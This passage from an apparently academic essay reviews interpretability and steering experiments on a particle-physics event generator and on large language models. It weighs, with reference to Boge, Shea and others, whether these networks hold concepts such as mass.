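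They did this for a range from about 30 to 37 GeV, where there is no particle, and found a direction that steered about half as strongly. So a direction that moves pairs in one range is, by itself, weak evidence that the network represents a particle there.

### Moving the peak and removing the direction

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues added the Z direction to the muons' activations in a million new events. At strengths between −1 and 1, the peak ranged from about 80 to 105 GeV. The number of pairs in each bin below 60 GeV changed by less than 4 per cent on average, not much more than random variation between runs. Most of this change was near the J/ψ. At strengths of −2 and 2, the peak reached about 70 and 115 GeV, and the average change below 60 GeV rose to 11 and 7 per cent.

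The gradients also predicted how far the peak would move. If $M(0)$ is the mass without steering, the prediction is

$$M(\alpha) \approx M(0)\,e^{0.122\,\alpha}.$$

The peak normally lies at 90.6 GeV, so it should move to about 102 GeV at a strength of 1 and to about 80 GeV at −1. The measured positions followed this curve closely for strengths from −3 to 3. Random directions of the same length left the peak between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the other masses more. This is much stronger evidence of control over one quantity than the pictures from Walrus provide.

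The control is imperfect because the peak also broadens as it moves. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues attribute this to some muon pairs responding more strongly than others. The directions they had built in the same way for the J/ψ and the Υ each moved the corresponding peak but broadened it even more.

They also observe that the muons' sideways momentum changes along with the peak, as the physics of the decay requires. This adds little evidence because it mostly follows from the mass formula. To give a pair of muons flying in opposite directions a larger mass, the network has to give them more energy.

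To test whether ShellFlow ordinarily uses the direction, they removed it by replacing the part of each event's activations that lies along it with that part's average over all muon pairs. The Z peak became about 18 per cent broader, and the masses below 60 GeV did not change measurably. Removing random directions broadened the peak by only 1 to 4 per cent. Removing the direction for the empty range between 30 and 37 GeV had no visible effect, so the Z differs in this respect from an arbitrary range of masses.

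Urquía-Calderón and colleagues altered something inside a trained network and found that the change affected the Z and little else. Neither Baldi and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues had evidence of this kind, because they did not alter anything inside a trained network.

But removing the Z direction has only a modest effect. ShellFlow still produces a Z peak without it, whereas ablating the tree units in the church generator removed trees. The direction seems to help the network place pairs precisely within the peak, and other activations must produce the peak itself. In Boge's terms, the direction may be part of a functional concept proxy for the mass of the Z.

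The same team repeated the search in two related networks trained on a smaller set of events. One has the same basic design as ShellFlow and gave similar results. The other, ShellGATr, has layers that respect the symmetries of special relativity. It needed stronger steering, and for the same shift of the Z, the steering disturbed the lower masses three times as much. The team does not know why. Both networks also had the auxiliary loss, so these repetitions do not show whether a Z direction would exist without it. The obvious way to test this would be to search the version of ShellFlow that produced a Z peak without the loss.

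### One particle at a time

A direction that moves only the Z is useful for adjusting a simulation, but it is an odd candidate for the concept of mass. A concept of mass should apply to the Z, the J/ψ and the Υ alike, just as Camp's dog applies one representation of threat to different animals. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues found a separate direction for each particle because they had set up the search to exclude anything the particles share. Their method therefore cannot show whether ShellFlow also has a common representation of mass.

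Urquía-Calderón and colleagues added the direction only to the muons' activations, and the other particles barely changed. They therefore altered the mass of certain muon pairs, which is narrower than altering the mass of the Z boson. A physicist who imagines that the Z has a mass of 100 GeV expects electron pairs from its decay to have that mass too. They say the method would be easy to apply to other particles but have so far tested it only on muons. If the direction found with muons also moved the electron peak, that would be good evidence that the network connects the two decays.

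A related test on a classifier did connect two properties. Tiourine and Thais (2026) looked for directions in a transformer that identifies jets, including jets from Higgs bosons that decay into charm quarks or into gluons. For jets of the charm type, adding the direction for the number of particles shifted the network's answers towards gluons. This fits the physics, since gluons tend to produce jets with more particles. A physicist might make the same inference, but a classifier that merely uses the number of particles as a clue would respond in the same way.

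A harder test of ShellFlow's output uses the Z's occasional decay into four electrons or muons instead of two. The four together have an invariant mass of about 91 GeV, so anyone who understands the peak in muon pairs as a particle that decays would expect a peak at the same place for these groups of four. When Kato and colleagues applied the usual selection for such events, the real data showed this peak and another at 125 GeV from the Higgs boson, but the generated events showed neither.

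Too little training would explain this result more simply than Boge's argument, which also predicts such a failure. Only about 1,400 real events passed the selection, and Kato and colleagues think that ShellFlow had too few examples to learn from and perhaps needed longer training. ShellFlow did reproduce the masses of lepton pairs combined with a photon, which include Z bosons that gave off a photon as they decayed, but it had learned from such events directly. A physicist would need very few examples in either case, because she would know that the same particle was decaying.

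## Language models, which have the words

Boge inferred that the collider network had no links between mass and decay, because in training it received only momenta and returned only a single number. The same inference fails for a language model, which learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, including physics books and articles where "mass", "particle" and "scattering" often occur together. A network that predicts such text well must pick up at least some of the ways people connect these words.

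Boge conceded that networks with several kinds of input, such as Google's language model PaLM, might be harder cases for his argument. He was less impressed by PaLM's ability to write out a chain of reasoning for its answers. He mentioned a worry that people had picked out the successful examples and that many other chains would make no sense.

A model's own statements are weak evidence of whether it understands concepts, as one of his epigraphs illustrates. Asked for an essay proving that a system trained on form can never learn meaning, GPT-3 wrote that AI systems "cannot understand the concepts behind those patterns". It would presumably have argued the opposite on request. Better evidence comes from experiments that change something inside a language model and record how its answers change.

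### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

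Language models also have units that respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of a language model. The second network used 30 million features that are inactive most of the time and easier to interpret than the model's own units. The researchers labelled the features from the texts that activated them, then traced which features raised which others. One path led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to features that promote the word "Austin". They also found a shortcut that worked alongside these two steps.

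The path was found in the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those that promote naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

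In the swap, the model applied the same step, from a state to its capital, to a state unrelated to the sentence. Nobody has shown this kind of recombination in the collider classifiers. But the swap is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can have a usable link between two representations, but not how common such links are.

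### One swap, several questions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran swaps on many more prompts and on newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The team looked for something similar in language models, starting from representations that a model can put into words.

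Their method finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in a text, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is how much a small change in those activations alters the last layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand texts. The model turns its last layer into a score for each token, so this average also gives the direction that most raises the score of, say, "spider". The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text and leaves a general readiness to use the word.

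The researchers swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of their directions in the activations. If the activations contain 5 units of the spider direction and 1 of the ant direction, the researchers change these to 1 and 5 and leave everything else alone. Given an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After this swap it answered 6, although neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the sentence or the answer.

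Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the appropriate new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to use the animal to arrive at the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, typically by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the spider direction includes a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

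A further experiment, by Gurnee and colleagues, comes closest to what Boge asks for. They replaced France with China in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. They made exactly the same change each time, and the model gave the answer for China in all three cases. This resembles the minimal semantic net, since the two countries contrast with each other and each combines with several other concepts.

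The swap worked less consistently on a wider range of material. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that had hardly registered along their own direction before the swap, so the model may represent them in a way that the method misses. For example, the method only finds directions for single tokens, and many concepts need more than one token.

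A representation can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and when they asked for the currency before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when they had inserted a French sentence.

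They found a similar division with line length. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines all have about the same number of characters and break its own lines in roughly the right place. A swap that turned lengths in the forties into lengths in the sixties did not affect this. But when the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

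Boge's distinction fits these results well, though he applied it to whole networks. Whatever breaks the lines works like a functional concept proxy for length, while the representation behind the answers can be used for several purposes, as a concept should be. The two are probably not independent, because the model must get the number it reports from somewhere. Still, one network seems able to have both, and correct line breaks alone would not show that it had the representation behind the answers.

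The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. When the range was wide, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did much better on arithmetic problems when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once. This is relevant to Boge's doubts about stated reasoning, because the written steps seem to help produce the answer. The model can read intermediate results from its own text when it cannot hold them internally. This doesn't show that the reasons a model writes down are always the ones that led to its answer.

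Anthropic's researchers were studying Anthropic's own models, so outside scrutiny is important. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Such comments can improve an interpretation, but they don't replace independent repetition of the experiments. Other researchers could try to repeat them on open models, for which the word directions are publicly available.

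The large set of swaps also included no concepts from physics. A test closer to the collider case would swap "muon" for "electron". The two particles have the same charge, but the muon is about 200 times heavier and, unlike the electron, decays. If the model has the relevant links, its answers about mass and decay should change and its answer about charge should stay the same.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

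People who can define a concept can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

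Mancoridis and colleagues explain why such failures matter with an account of exams. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake. Let an interpretation $f$ assign 1 or 0 to every possible use of a concept, depending on whether it counts the use as valid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A small set of questions $S$ is a good exam if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

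$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

The guarantee covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and so pass the exam but still make mistakes elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The researchers graded some of the work themselves and recruited economics students and behavioural scientists to grade much of the rest.

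The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model then failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent in the first column. (The published figures for that column are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing counts as 1.)

| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
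|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A model that can define a rhyme scheme but not use it seems to have only a proxy in Boge's sense. But some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, since many people can explain what a sonnet is but could not write a good one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but these are weaker evidence than people's scores on the same tasks would be. The errors in recognising examples are harder to attribute to a lack of skill, because that task requires no talent for writing. Even on that task, the models were right nearly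 three quarters of the time, so they had links between the definition and its uses, though unreliable ones.

Unreliability is still a problem for attributing concepts to these models, since Boge requires concepts to be fairly stable. Mancoridis and colleagues tested stability by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini only about 1.5 per cent.

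Another of their tests gives a different ranking. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then answered them, making some answers slightly wrong on purpose. It then graded its answers. Claude once worked out correctly that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's about 23 per cent. Because the two tests rank the models' consistency differently, neither can be a simple measure of how stable a model's concepts are.

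All seven models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for models from 2026. Scores on other tests have changed quickly. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for scientific thinking in physics, GPT-5.4 succeeded at the first attempt in 0.9 per cent of cases and its successor GPT-5.5 in 21.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 26.4 per cent, and 50 per cent with five attempts. These results show that one version's failure rate is a poor guide to the next version's, although the benchmark does not compare definitions with uses.

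### Are links among words enough?

Suppose a woman learns from an invented glossary that a dorn is a kind of pell, that every dorn decays into two vicks, and that a pell cannot decay into anything heavier than itself. She can infer that two vicks together are no heavier than a dorn, and if somebody swapped the entries for "dorn" and "vick", her answers would change accordingly. But she doesn't know what dorns are or whether they exist. She does know what "heavy" means from lifting things. A model trained only on text lacks even that experience, so one might doubt that its links connect anything with content.

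Boge reports that Rodney Brooks raised this doubt in 1991, arguing that nothing in an AI system has semantic content. People can describe what happens inside the system in meaningful terms, but they supply the meaning. On this view, the experiment with France and China shows only that one pattern can replace another in several calculations. Boge is less certain that Brooks's claim still holds, because methods for interpreting networks seem to find content in them.

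Defenders of language models can point out that most people have never analysed a particle collision and also know about the Z boson only through words. Their beliefs are about the Z because those beliefs came, through books and teachers, from physicists who measured it. The sentences in a model's training data come from the same physicists. If the Z had a different mass, articles would give a different figure for it, and so would a model trained on them. So the model's representation depends on the world, though indirectly.

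A printed table of particle masses depends on measurements in the same way, but it has no concepts. The defence therefore requires evidence that the model can use what it has learned, such as the swaps, as well as this dependence. Whether the two are enough depends partly on what counts as having a concept.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks this choice is partly up to us. In his reply to Sarah Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a discussion of his book, he treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. On his own demanding account of human thinking, concepts let people combine ideas freely, but also call on more specialised abilities, such as imagining how something looks or moves. Someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door can picture turning it on its side and use the result in further reasoning. This also takes working memory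 and control over attention.

Fisher had pointed out that language models seem to lack much of this, including a map of space and representations tied to the senses and to movement. Shea agrees that they therefore cannot think with concepts in the way he describes. But he allows for a definition that requires only the ability to combine representations for any purpose. Young children, some animals and some computer systems might then have concepts, though having concepts would explain less about what they can do. He sees no need to choose between the definitions, as long as people say which abilities they mean and what those abilities explain.

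Shea also doubts that the line between words and the senses is as sharp as it looks. A language model might learn from text alone which colours resemble which, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue. He leaves open whether it would then have a representation of colour in which it could run something like a simulation. The same question arises in a simpler form for mass, because a text can state exactly how one mass compares with another. Having only words may limit a model less for a theoretical quantity like mass than for colour.

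A language model may lose the ability to recognise a quantity such as mass in data that nobody has described in words. The three language models that had to fill in missing gravitational forces mostly failed when the numbers had no label. An equivalent test for mass would be to give a model a long list of unlabelled muon energies and directions and ask what produced them. A physicist would find the peak at the mass of the Z and infer that a particle had decayed. To do the same, a model would need to connect the measurements with the words, and the collider networks had only the measurements.
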